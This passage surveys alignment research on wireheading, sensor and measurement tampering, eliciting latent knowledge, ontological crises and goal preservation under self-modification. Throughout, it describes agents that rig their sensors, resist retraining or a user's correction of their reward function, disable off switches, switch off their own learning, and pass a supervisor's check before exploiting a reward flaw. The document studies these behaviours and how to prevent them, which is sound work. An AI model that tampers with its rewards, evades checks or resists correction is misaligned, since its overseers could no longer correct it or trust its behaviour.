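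In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can calculate everything that will happen, so it has no need to keep observing. In the 2015 book, Hibbard answers that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can predict it perfectly. This gives an agent a reason to keep making some observations, but the part of the world that its utility depends on might still be predictable for long periods. During those periods the agent would be indifferent to the delusion box, and a small side benefit, such as saving energy, could lead the agent to use it.

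Errors in the model cause errors in the utility. An agent with a poor model will also have more basic problems than wireheading. Hibbard's example is an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. A comment on the *Save the princess* post describes a less obvious problem. If the world is too complex for any of the agent's models to reproduce, the agent selects approximate models that predict its observations well, but they may be inaccurate about the things its utility function is supposed to measure.

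The specification may also match nothing in the model, or several things at once. Hibbard accepts that the agent would then either fail or have to keep learning in the hope of finding a match. In some cases more learning cannot help. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes two states with different rewards that the agent cannot tell apart, whatever it does. The post therefore proposes to define states by their observable consequences. It proves that, for suitable reward functions on such states, there is always an experiment that gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average.

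Everitt and colleagues reach a similar condition in their analysis of Hibbard's design, which they call belief-based rewards. If the agent learns its model by predicting observations, this training encourages the model to represent progress on the task only if some possible observations would reveal that progress. Their grid world of rocks and diamonds meets this condition. The agent's view is accurate at first, and the agent can restore it after adding fake diamonds, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps the model predict future views. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent may be able to earn reward by reaching those belief states without doing the task.

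A related dispute on LessWrong concerns how much designers must know about delusion boxes. In *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, Alex Mennen proposed a version of AIXI whose utility function takes as input the agent's actions and the whole program that might be running the world. This agent averages over all programs that fit the history, whereas Hibbard's uses only the most probable one. Mennen wrote that his agent would be in no danger of wireheading. Anja, who wrote *Save the princess*, objected that this is true only if designers can specify which environments contain delusion boxes. Her own proof that an agent with a well-specified utility function would not build a delusion box assumes that they have already done so.

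A reply in the comments pointed out that AIXI would consider both a program that really does something and a program that only imitates its output. This would help the agent judge how likely each program is, but somebody must still write a utility function that gives the two programs different values. Hibbard's design depends on matching the specification to the right part of the model.

### Utility functions that endorse delusion

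In an appendix to their wireheading paper, Everitt and Hutter identify a condition that the utility function has to meet. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, i, which for the chess player includes the board, and a second part, d, which describes what the agent's sensors do to the judge's reward before the agent receives it. The utility function must be *inner-state-based*, meaning that it depends only on i, so that for a given i, u(i, d) has the same value for every d.

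Their theorem is that, for an agent with such a function, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ B(i | a) · u(i), summed over inner states i,

where B(i | a) is the agent's probability of reaching inner state i by action a. The proof takes one step. The value of an action is the sum of B(i, d | a) · u(i) over all combinations of i and d. Since u(i) is the same for every d, the probabilities for the different sensor states simply add up to B(i | a), and d disappears. The agent has nothing to gain by changing d for its own sake.

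The condition is necessary because sensors are part of the world, and a function of the world's state can therefore reward the agent for corrupting them. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is the utility function

u(s) = d(u′(s)),

where u′(s) is the reward the judge issues in state s, and d is whatever the sensors do to it. This function copies the reward that the agent receives. If the chess player leaves its sensors alone, its utility is the judge's verdict. If it rigs them to report 1 in all cases, its utility is 1 even when it has lost the game. It therefore has the same reason to rig them as a reward-seeker.

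The same thing would happen in Hibbard's four-step environment if the specification "the environment variable that is observed" wrongly matched the observation o instead of the hidden value s. The agent's model of the world would be just as accurate as before, but the agent could switch on the box and display its own previous bet, earning 1 at every step instead of 0.875.

Everitt and Hutter report in a footnote that Hibbard privately told them model-based utility functions are different in spirit from inner-state-based ones. They do not give his reasons, and they add that a similar argument against wireheading seems to apply to both.

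Everitt and Hutter's theorem rules out a motive for corrupting the sensors, but their agent also has no motive to protect them, because it acts only once and has no later decisions for which it might need accurate information. In Hibbard's argument, the agent has a motive to protect its sensors, but only if the utility function does not already reward it for what they report.

A utility function may also come close to meeting the condition. Everitt and Hutter show that if corrupting the sensors can change the utility of any inner state by at most ε, it can change the value of an action by at most ε. If ε were 0.1 for the chess player, rigging the sensors and losing the game would be worth at most −0.9, far below the 0.4 that honest play was worth in the earlier example.

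Everitt and Hutter suggest one way to construct such functions. If the agent stores the state of the world as a long string of bits, the function could apply the same small calculation to every short stretch of the string and add up the results. Corrupted sensors would affect only a few stretches and so have little effect on the total. This assumes that the string is laid out much like the real world, that designers care roughly equally about all parts of the world, and that the sensors take up only a small part of the string. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether these assumptions are plausible and whether such a construction is needed.

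Designers who write a single utility function by hand can try to define it without referring to the sensors. A value learner starts with many candidate functions, which may include one that copies the observed reward. That function matches every reward the agent receives, even if the agent has corrupted its sensors, so the rewards alone can never rule it out. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent may give such functions too little prior probability for them to affect its behaviour.

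Both arguments also assume that the agent knows which part of its model represents the thing it is supposed to value. Hibbard expects the agent to keep revising its model, and notes that these revisions may change how the specification matches the model.

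## What happens to the utility when the world model changes

A utility function defined over a world model's states depends on how the model encodes the world, so the same function may reward something different after designers retrain or replace the model.

### Rewards that read the agent's beliefs

Everitt and colleagues analyse the problem for belief-based rewards, their version of Hibbard's proposal. An agent that plans with a predictive model usually keeps a belief state, which summarises the parts of its history that help predict future observations. The belief state may be a list of probabilities for the hidden states of the world, or the internal activity of a neural network. A belief-based reward function takes the belief state as input, so observations affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes.

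In their example, two models store the same confidence in state 1 differently, the original as (0.9, 0.1) and the replacement as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the designers want state 1 and write a reward function that returns the first number in the pair. The agent's belief earns a reward of 0.9 with the original model but only 0.1 with the replacement. With the replacement, the agent can raise its reward to 1 by making certain that the world is in state 2.

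An agent that considers such changes when it plans can foresee that its later self will work towards state 2. Certainty of state 2 is worth 0 under its present encoding, so it has a reason to prevent its model from being replaced. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. If it could also edit the reward function, it might accept the new model and make the function read the second number instead. An agent that protects its model also keeps the model's mistakes, and may resist retraining that would correct them.

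The incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its present model will guide all its future actions. The causal diagram for this agent has no path from its actions through the future model to the reward it is maximising. The agent must also assume that its later selves will not treat the new model as information about the world. Otherwise, it might still want to influence the model.

Both results assume that the model is private, meaning that the agent's beliefs affect the world only through its actions. An overseer who inspected the beliefs and shut the agent down because of them would break this assumption.

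The reward function's meaning can still change once the incentive is removed. If designers swap the model but not the function, an agent that ignores such changes will allow the swap and then pursue state 2, so somebody still has to fit the function to the new encoding. Everitt and colleagues offer only the limited reassurance that, because the agent does not interfere with its own model, the relation between the world and its beliefs stays stable enough for a reward function to interpret, at least in principle.

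### Rewards that read the whole history

A reward function could instead take the record of the agent's actions and observations as its input. The possible records are the same whichever model the agent uses, so changing the model cannot change the reward the function assigns to each record.

Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward function can prevent input tampering whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. The history includes every action the agent has taken, so the function can reward the agent only while it has followed that policy. In the grid world with fake diamonds, the function would reward an agent that takes one step up, one step to the right and then stops. An agent that went to collect fake diamonds would get no reward, however many appeared in its view.

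Such a function has little practical use, because designers who knew the right policy could program it directly. They would want a function that recognises success even when the agent achieves it in ways they had not thought of. That function would have to determine from a long record whether the diamonds in view were real, and the agent's belief state may already contain that inference. History-based rewards avoid the encoding problem but require the reward function to do more interpretation. They also give no protection against an agent that replaces the reward function, since the old function can no longer penalise it.

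### Translating a utility function into a new model

De Blanc uses the term *ontological crisis* for a change of model that leaves the agent's utility function undefined. An ontology here is the set of states or entities the agent uses to describe the world. De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into the old one and applying the old utility function there. If U is the old function and φ is the translation, the new utility of a state s is U(φ(s)). If the translation spreads a state over several old states with different probabilities, its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

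The method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, such a model receives an action, moves to a new state with some probability and produces a sensor reading. De Blanc looks for φ and a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, translating the new model's current state into the old model, applying an action there and translating the result back should give a result close to what the new model predicts directly. The sensor readings should also agree.

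Let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of transition probabilities for an action in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ their tables of sensor readings. The maps should make

φ⁻¹T₀φ close to T₁, and A₀φ close to A₁,

and do the same with the models exchanged. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and chooses the maps with the smallest total.

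The method uses only the structure of the models, so the order in which their states are listed doesn't matter. It could therefore handle the reversed pair of numbers, provided that states 1 and 2 produce different readings or respond differently to actions. Otherwise, the method could not distinguish the two states.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. A program started with random translations between the two models and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs gave the translation below. The last column applies that translation to a different goal, added here for illustration, whose value rises from 0 to 3 along the old corridor.

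| New location | Old location | Utility for reaching the right end | Utility for moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The original goal is fully preserved. De Blanc also notes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, but this works much better for the ends than for the middle. The new middle location returns to itself with a probability of only 28 per cent, and otherwise almost always ends up as one of its neighbours. The translation would be less certain for an agent that cared about the exact middle.

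De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The matching criterion can also assign the wrong utility to a state. Suppose the old model has one state for "diamond in the vault", and the new model distinguishes a real diamond from a replica that gives the same sensor readings and responds to actions in the same way. The method would translate both into the old state and value them equally, although the diamond's owner would not.

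In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which concepts are certain to have a counterpart in another model. They consider two agents that make identical predictions about two observables but explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable accounts for everything the two observables have in common. An agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other agent's, whatever that may be, if and only if it could work out its own variable from either observable alone. The condition is necessary because the other agent might use one of the observables as its hidden variable.

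The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both requirements. Separate regions have the same temperature, and once it is known, the details of one region reveal nothing more about another. De Blanc's agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature might therefore still be able to identify temperature in a quantum model. But the theorem requires both models to predict the same observations, whereas an agent often adopts a new model because it predicts better. The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists without providing one. The presence of a real diamond in a vault may not meet the requirements at all, because nobody can determine this from a camera that is showing a recording.

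### Asking a model what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies the translation problem for a model that learned its own encoding. Its example is the SmartVault, an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to them.

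Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture. People watching the footage could not detect the tampering, but the predictor must somehow represent it to predict the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an addition to the predictor that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, a belief-based reward function needs the same ability.

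The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases that people understand and hope that it answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's beliefs into human concepts and answers from those. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond.
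- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can see what happened. When tampering is good enough to fool people, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, so the SmartVault again has an incentive to tamper. Mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so fits those answers better than the direct translator does.

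Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator. A complexity penalty might work because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the translator grows more complex as the predictor's model moves further from human concepts, while the simulator does not. They also consider favouring reporters that answer from early stages of the predictor's computation, before it has worked out the final footage. In their counterexample, a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer early would therefore do best to report what people will believe.

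The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed direction. Its 2022 follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposed to detect tampering by checking whether a model predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there or because someone has rigged the camera. By 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* listed most of the approaches in the 2021 report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing".

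In 2026 a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the 2022 idea was "mostly on the back burner", and that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now works mainly on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. It has an algorithm that does this more efficiently than sampling for one simple kind of network, on average over possible weights. In *returning to arc*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

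### Experiments on detecting falsified measurements

Researchers have meanwhile tested simpler methods on language models. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond story into short Python programs. A "protector" and a "robber" alter a list that at first contains a diamond, and three measurements then check the list's shine, hardness and printed description. In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains and altered code returns the right shine and description.

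A detector may be trained on simple programs, in which the measurements are always right, and on harder ones, in which they may be false, but without the true answers for the harder programs. Across four datasets, Roger and colleagues' techniques beat simple baselines in most cases but fell short of the best possible performance. Training on the true answers made the diamond task easy, so the models could tell real diamonds from faked measurements. The difficulty was getting them to learn to do so without the answers. The researchers wrote the tampering into the diamond programs themselves, so the results do not show how well the techniques would detect tampering that an AI had devised to evade them.

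Many later methods use a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from models whose outputs were wrong. This supports the premise that a model can contain knowledge that does not appear in its outputs, but a probe still has to find the right concept.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether it does. Some of their methods learned from easy labelled examples, much like the basic reporter, and others used no labels. In one test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, while a character in the prompt agreed with one at random. The character's opinion resembles what a human simulator would report, since it is a person's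 belief and may be false. Features like this opinion reduced accuracy, especially when they were prominent. On a set of political statements, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. No method performed reliably across the tests, and combining methods helped only partly.

A method without labels also cannot find a preference that only its designers hold. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with an imaginary judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Its method did no better than chance at identifying the preferred poems.

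Even a probe that separates honest from falsified reports well on average may miss most of the falsified ones when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents at work. Given one record with falsification and one without, the probe ranked them correctly about 98 per cent of the time. When false alarms were limited to 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified cases, and at 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe used the activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same records, so it detected signs of falsification in the records rather than Gemini's beliefs.

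Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built something close to a belief-based reward. They trained probes on the internal activity of Gemma 3, a language model from Google, to judge whether the model had properly withdrawn or corrected a false claim, then used the probes' scores as part of the reward for training a copy of the model. The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Most of the rest came from inserting its corrections into the text as it wrote. The researchers trained the probes on verdicts from another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the probes may reproduce its mistakes.

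During training, the probes read the activity of the original model, whose weights stayed fixed, as it processed the copy's answers. The copy therefore could not earn reward by changing its own encoding, although it might still find answers that the original model misjudged. Prasad and colleagues also ran the probes on the trained copy to choose the best of several corrections. This assumes that the two models still encode the relevant concepts in much the same way, which Prasad and colleagues expected because both started from the same weights.

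## Whether an agent would rewrite its own utility function

An agent that plans ahead may resist a new world model because the change would redirect its later self. The same reasoning applies more directly to its utility function. If the agent rewrote the function, its later self would pursue different goals, and the present function would usually rate that future low. But an agent that wants high utility might also notice that it could rewrite the function to rate everything highly. Whether it would do so depends on how it calculates the value of its actions.

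### The goal-preservation argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drive" to mean a tendency that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. One such drive is to protect the utility function. The transcript of a 2008 talk based on the paper, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), contains the argument, which has four premises:

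1. The system chooses the actions that it expects to do most for its goals.
2. Changing its own software or hardware is one of the available actions, and it affects everything the system does afterwards.
3. After the change, the system will pursue whatever goals it then has.
4. The system can predict this, and it judges the prediction by the goals it has now.

The system will therefore usually reject a change to its goals. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would later destroy what it now values, so it has a reason to refuse. The argument needs both claims in its last premise, that the system foresees the effect of the change and that it judges that effect by its present goals.

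Omohundro doubts that designers could avoid the issue by forbidding self-modification. A capable system would try to get around any barrier protecting its code. If its designers made it averse to changing its own code, it could build another agent to do the forbidden calculations, or write a new layer of software on top of its existing code and change only that layer.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a design with this kind of protection. The machine starts with a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. It rewrites its code only after the proof searcher finds a proof that making that rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the rewrite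 also has to be better than waiting for a later one.

The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher and the utility function. But it can adopt a new utility function only if it first proves that the switch is better by the old function's standard. A function that rated everything at 1 would pass this test only if adopting it led to higher utility as measured by the old function.

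Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, however much computing power it has. Requiring a proof also does not guarantee that the machine stays intelligent. If the environment gives the most reward for repeating one action forever as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### Hibbard's Proposition 4

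Hibbard gives a mathematical version of the argument. In Hibbard's extension of the basic model, a policy picks an action and also the policy that the agent will use next. If policy π picks action a′ and next policy π′ after history h, its value is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′).

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and v(π′, ha′) is the average value of π′ over the observations that might follow a′. The same utility function u appears at every step, whatever the agent turns into. The agent's own policy, π*, always picks the action and next policy with the highest value. Proposition 4 states that π* always picks itself as the next policy, on three assumptions:

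- The discount γ is constant. If it varied, the agent might rank two outcomes differently as they came closer, and so might want to bind its later self.
- The environment cannot read or change the agent's program. Otherwise somebody could offer the agent a reward for altering itself, as in the Simpleton Gambit.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. If changing and not changing are equally good, it does not change.

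The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history π* picks a different policy, π′. By the strict-gain rule, π′ must be worth more than π* would be after the same action. These values are averages over possible observations, so π′ must be worth more after at least one observation. Both policies then face the same history and receive the same utility for it, so π′ can be worth more only if it picks something better next than π* does. This is impossible, because π* by definition picks the best action and next policy available.

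Hibbard defends the strict-gain rule by arguing that an agent has no reason to put effort into changing itself if it gains nothing. Schmidhuber's machine follows the same rule. An earlier model by Orseau and Ring did not specify how an agent would choose between equally good programs.

Hibbard argues that Proposition 4 does not prevent an agent from improving its predictions. The agent improves its beliefs by comparing them with past observations, which the basic model already allows. It cannot use its present beliefs about the future to show that different beliefs would be more accurate, but it can evaluate changes to its utility function by looking ahead.

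### Three ways to value the future

In a 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues study self-modification without the strict-gain rule and in agents that value the future in other ways. At every step, their agent chooses an ordinary action together with its next policy or its next utility function. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, since it allows any modification at any time. Real self-modification might be deliberate, as when a robot plugs itself into a computer to patch its code, or accidental, as when a Mars rover hits a rock and damages its computer. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because a policy already specifies how the agent will respond to every possible history.

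Each agent values an action by the utility it expects at the next step plus the discounted value of continuing from there. The agents differ in which utility function they use for this calculation and which policy they expect to control their later actions.

Everitt and colleagues apply the distinction to the chess agent that can send a command setting its own utility to 1 in every situation. The table adds invented numbers, with a win worth 1 and any other result worth 0. The agent wins 70 per cent of its games if it keeps its utility function and 10 per cent if it rewrites the function, because it then has no reason to choose good moves.

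| Agent | Judges future games by | Expects its future moves to come from | Value per game of leaving the function alone | Value per game of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will have then | either policy | 0.7 | 1 |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present policy | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Realistic | its present function | the policy it will have then | 0.7 | 0.1 |

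By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value from a policy of always choosing the utility function that equals 1 everywhere, whatever else the agent does. Utility cannot exceed 1 at any step, and this policy obtains 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is 10. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts how badly its later self will play, because the new function assigns 1 to any move. According to Everitt and colleagues, in the worst case the agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, while in milder cases it would not mind being shut down. They do not work out when each case would occur.

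Theorem 15 states that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in a modification at one step. The agent expects its present policy to stay in control, and its beliefs and utility function ignore past modifications, so it predicts the same future either way. It therefore has no reason to modify itself or to avoid doing so by accident. An ignorant Mars rover might drive over the rock if that were the shortest route.

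Theorem 16 shows that if the realistic agent's first policy maximises the realistic value, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the current policy acts optimally and a possible replacement would choose a worse action after some observation. Because the agent's beliefs give every observation a probability above zero, the replacement has a lower expected value than the first policy, so an optimal policy would not adopt it. Any policy the agent does adopt must therefore also act optimally.

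The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy might behave badly after actions the agent never takes. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what the realistic value measures. The theorem adds that the agent's successors do equally well.

Theorem 16 improves on Hibbard's Proposition 4 by covering every optimal policy, so it holds however the agent chooses between equally good options. The agent may still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but not in a way that makes its choices worse. Proposition 4 shows only that an agent can act optimally without ever modifying itself, and Hibbard needs the strict-gain rule to ensure that it does so. Proposition 4 is also true of ignorant agents, so it does not separate a design that avoids harmful changes from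 one that is indifferent to them.

Later summaries can omit part of this result. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the conclusion is that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates the future with its current utility function. But the agent must also foresee how the modification would change its behaviour. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function without foreseeing this, and the same passage mentions the risk from its indifference.

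### A user who corrects the reward function

Theorem 16 measures success by the original utility function, which may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues examine this case in their 2021 tampering paper, using the grid of rocks and diamonds with a reward function that at first rewards rocks. The agent starts directly above the user's square, with a wall on its right. If it walks straight ahead, the user corrects the function to reward diamonds, but the agent can avoid the correction by going around the square.

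The standard agent maximises the reward it will observe at each future step, as computed by the reward function in place at that step. Everitt and colleagues compare it with current-reward-function agents, which evaluate all future states with the function they have now. If R(S; Θ) is the reward that function Θ gives to state S, then at step k the standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps t, while a current-reward-function agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

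When a current-reward-function agent's reward function changes, the agent starts to judge everything by the new one. It may therefore push rocks into the goal area for a while and later remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. They distinguish agents that take it into account when planning, foreseeing that a corrected function will guide their later actions, from agents that ignore it and plan as though no correction will come.

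Consider an example with invented payoffs, one rock and one diamond. The original function gives +1 for each step that the rock is in the goal area and −1 for each step that the diamond is there, and the corrected function does the reverse. The agent can walk through the user's square, go round it, or change the diamond setting to +1 while avoiding the user. It then delivers whatever its current function rewards, and collects reward for 10, 9 or 7 steps respectively.

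| Plan | Value to the standard agent | Value to the agent that foresees correction | Value to the agent that ignores correction | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the user's square | 10 | −10 | **10** | 10 |
| Round the user | 9 | **9** | 9 | −9 |
| Change the diamond setting | **14** | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The standard agent again tampers and delivers both objects, for a reward of 2 per step. The agent that foresees correction knows that if it meets the user, it will later deliver the diamond. Its current function assigns −10 to that delivery, so it avoids the user and gathers the rock.

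The agent that ignores correction expects to deliver the rock whichever way it goes, so it takes the quickest route, which passes through the user's square. After that, its function rewards diamonds, so it delivers the diamond. These choices match those Everitt and colleagues derive for the optimal agents in their grid.

In the causal diagram for the agent that foresees correction, a path runs from its first action to the next reward function, then to its next action, and then through the resulting state to the reward it is maximising. Planning as though no change will come removes both the path and the incentive, as it does with the predictive model. *The Veto Variable* concludes more generally from the two papers that an agent has a formally derived incentive to modify any human enforcement that stands between it and its goal. This holds only for an agent that foresees correction.

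An agent that ignores correction does not seek it either. In the example, the agent meets the user only because the quickest route goes through them. If that route bypassed the user, the agent would deliver the rock. If it crossed one of the squares that change the settings, the agent would alter its own utility function. Value learners, by contrast, may have a reason to visit the user.

The agent that ignores correction makes plans the same way as the ignorant agent of 2016. This was a fault in the earlier paper because the agent might damage itself, but an advantage in the later one because the agent lets people correct it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its function from accidents or to let the user change it.

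### The cost of protecting the function

An agent that protects its utility function also protects any mistakes in it, just as an agent that protects its world model protects mistakes in that model. The agent has most to lose, as judged by its current utility function, from corrections that would greatly change its behaviour, and these are also the corrections its designers have most reason to make.

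According to the 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues, one drawback of the realistic design is that a value learner has a motive to turn off its learning if each new estimate simply replaces its goal.

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants tea and a 40 per cent chance that the owner wants coffee. It can ask before making a drink. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1.

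If the assistant treats its best guess as its goal, its present goal is to make tea. If it asks, there is a 40 per cent chance that its goal will change and it will make coffee, which its present goal values at −1. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, while making tea without asking is worth 1. So the assistant does not ask, and it would disable any process that might change its goal.

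The values are reversed if the assistant instead aims to make whatever its owner wants and is unsure whether that is tea or coffee. Making tea without asking is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Asking is worth 1, because the assistant will then make the right drink. Hearing the answer doesn't change its aim, so it doesn't need to avoid learning the answer to protect that aim.

Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may turn off exploration. Designers sometimes make an agent try actions that seem inferior so that it does not get stuck with false beliefs about the world. This typically lowers the utility the agent expects, so the agent has a reason to remove the requirement.

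### Reasons to change the function anyway

An agent may judge the future by its present utility function and still gain by changing it, if the change has benefits of its own. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues excludes such cases with three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect it. The agent might then change its function to convince them that it will cooperate.
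- It is *uninformative*, meaning that it reveals nothing about how the world will respond to the agent's actions. This fails if the user's reaction to an altered function would tell the agent something useful, in which case the agent might alter it as an experiment.
- It is *state-based*, meaning that the reward for a state does not depend on which reward function the agent has at the time. This fails if the function rewards the agent for having a particular function.

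When all three conditions hold, an agent that foresees correction has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it. For an agent that ignores correction, privacy and the state-based condition are enough, because it also assumes that its later selves will learn nothing from the function.

Omohundro described three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because an agent stores its utility function physically in the world. One is an agent whose utility is the total time its stored function has the value zero. The best way for this agent to maximise its utility is to rewrite the stored function, so the state-based assumption fails. Omohundro thinks designers would probably not want such a system.

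The other two exceptions violate the privacy assumption. A very large utility function might take up so much storage that the agent would gain by deleting the parts it did not expect to use. In a conflict, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its function, even revenge that would harm the agent itself, and show the modified function to its opponent. A credible threat can deter an attack. Advanced agents that could read each other's code might often be in this position, so privacy may be the hardest of the three assumptions to satisfy.

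Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues leave agents that have to learn this to later work. Until such an agent learned that hitting a rock could damage its computer, its realistic way of valuing the future would not protect it.

### Which learning algorithms ignore interference

The agents in these theorems plan ideally. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, asked a similar question about algorithms that learn from experience. They tested whether an agent would learn to avoid interference with its actions, rather than with its reward function. For example, a supervisor might stop the agent from moving, or damage might make its movements random.

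Most of the algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what the agent will do next. For that second part, Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action. Sarsa uses the value of the agent's own next action, which can be defined in two ways when something interferes with what the agent does. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the agent's policy, even if the agent ends up doing something else, while *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the agent carries out. The last method, an evolution strategy, varies the whole policy and keeps the variations that earn the most total reward.

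Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, given enough experience, learn the policy that would be best if nothing interfered. If Empirical Sarsa converges to a policy, that policy accounts for interference at later steps but not at the current one. The evolution strategy accounts for interference at both current and later steps.

They then tested the algorithms on three small tasks. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later movements random.

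The third task lets the agent work in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what the agent would do in the simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort, and the agent receives a reward of −3.

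| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Behaviour in the oversight task | Reward if its choice takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, would exploit in both places | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, would exploit in both places | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits it | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Chooses reality, would behave well in the simulation, exploits reality | 3 |

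The policies in the oversight task were the same in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy received the most reward by learning to pass the check and then exploit the flaw in the reward. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, despite their low reward, because these two algorithms make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Each algorithm behaved well in either the off-switch task or the whisky task and badly in the other. An algorithm that ignores interference leaves the off switch alone but does not protect itself from the whisky. Everitt and colleagues found the same conflict between accepting correction and avoiding accidents in the theory.

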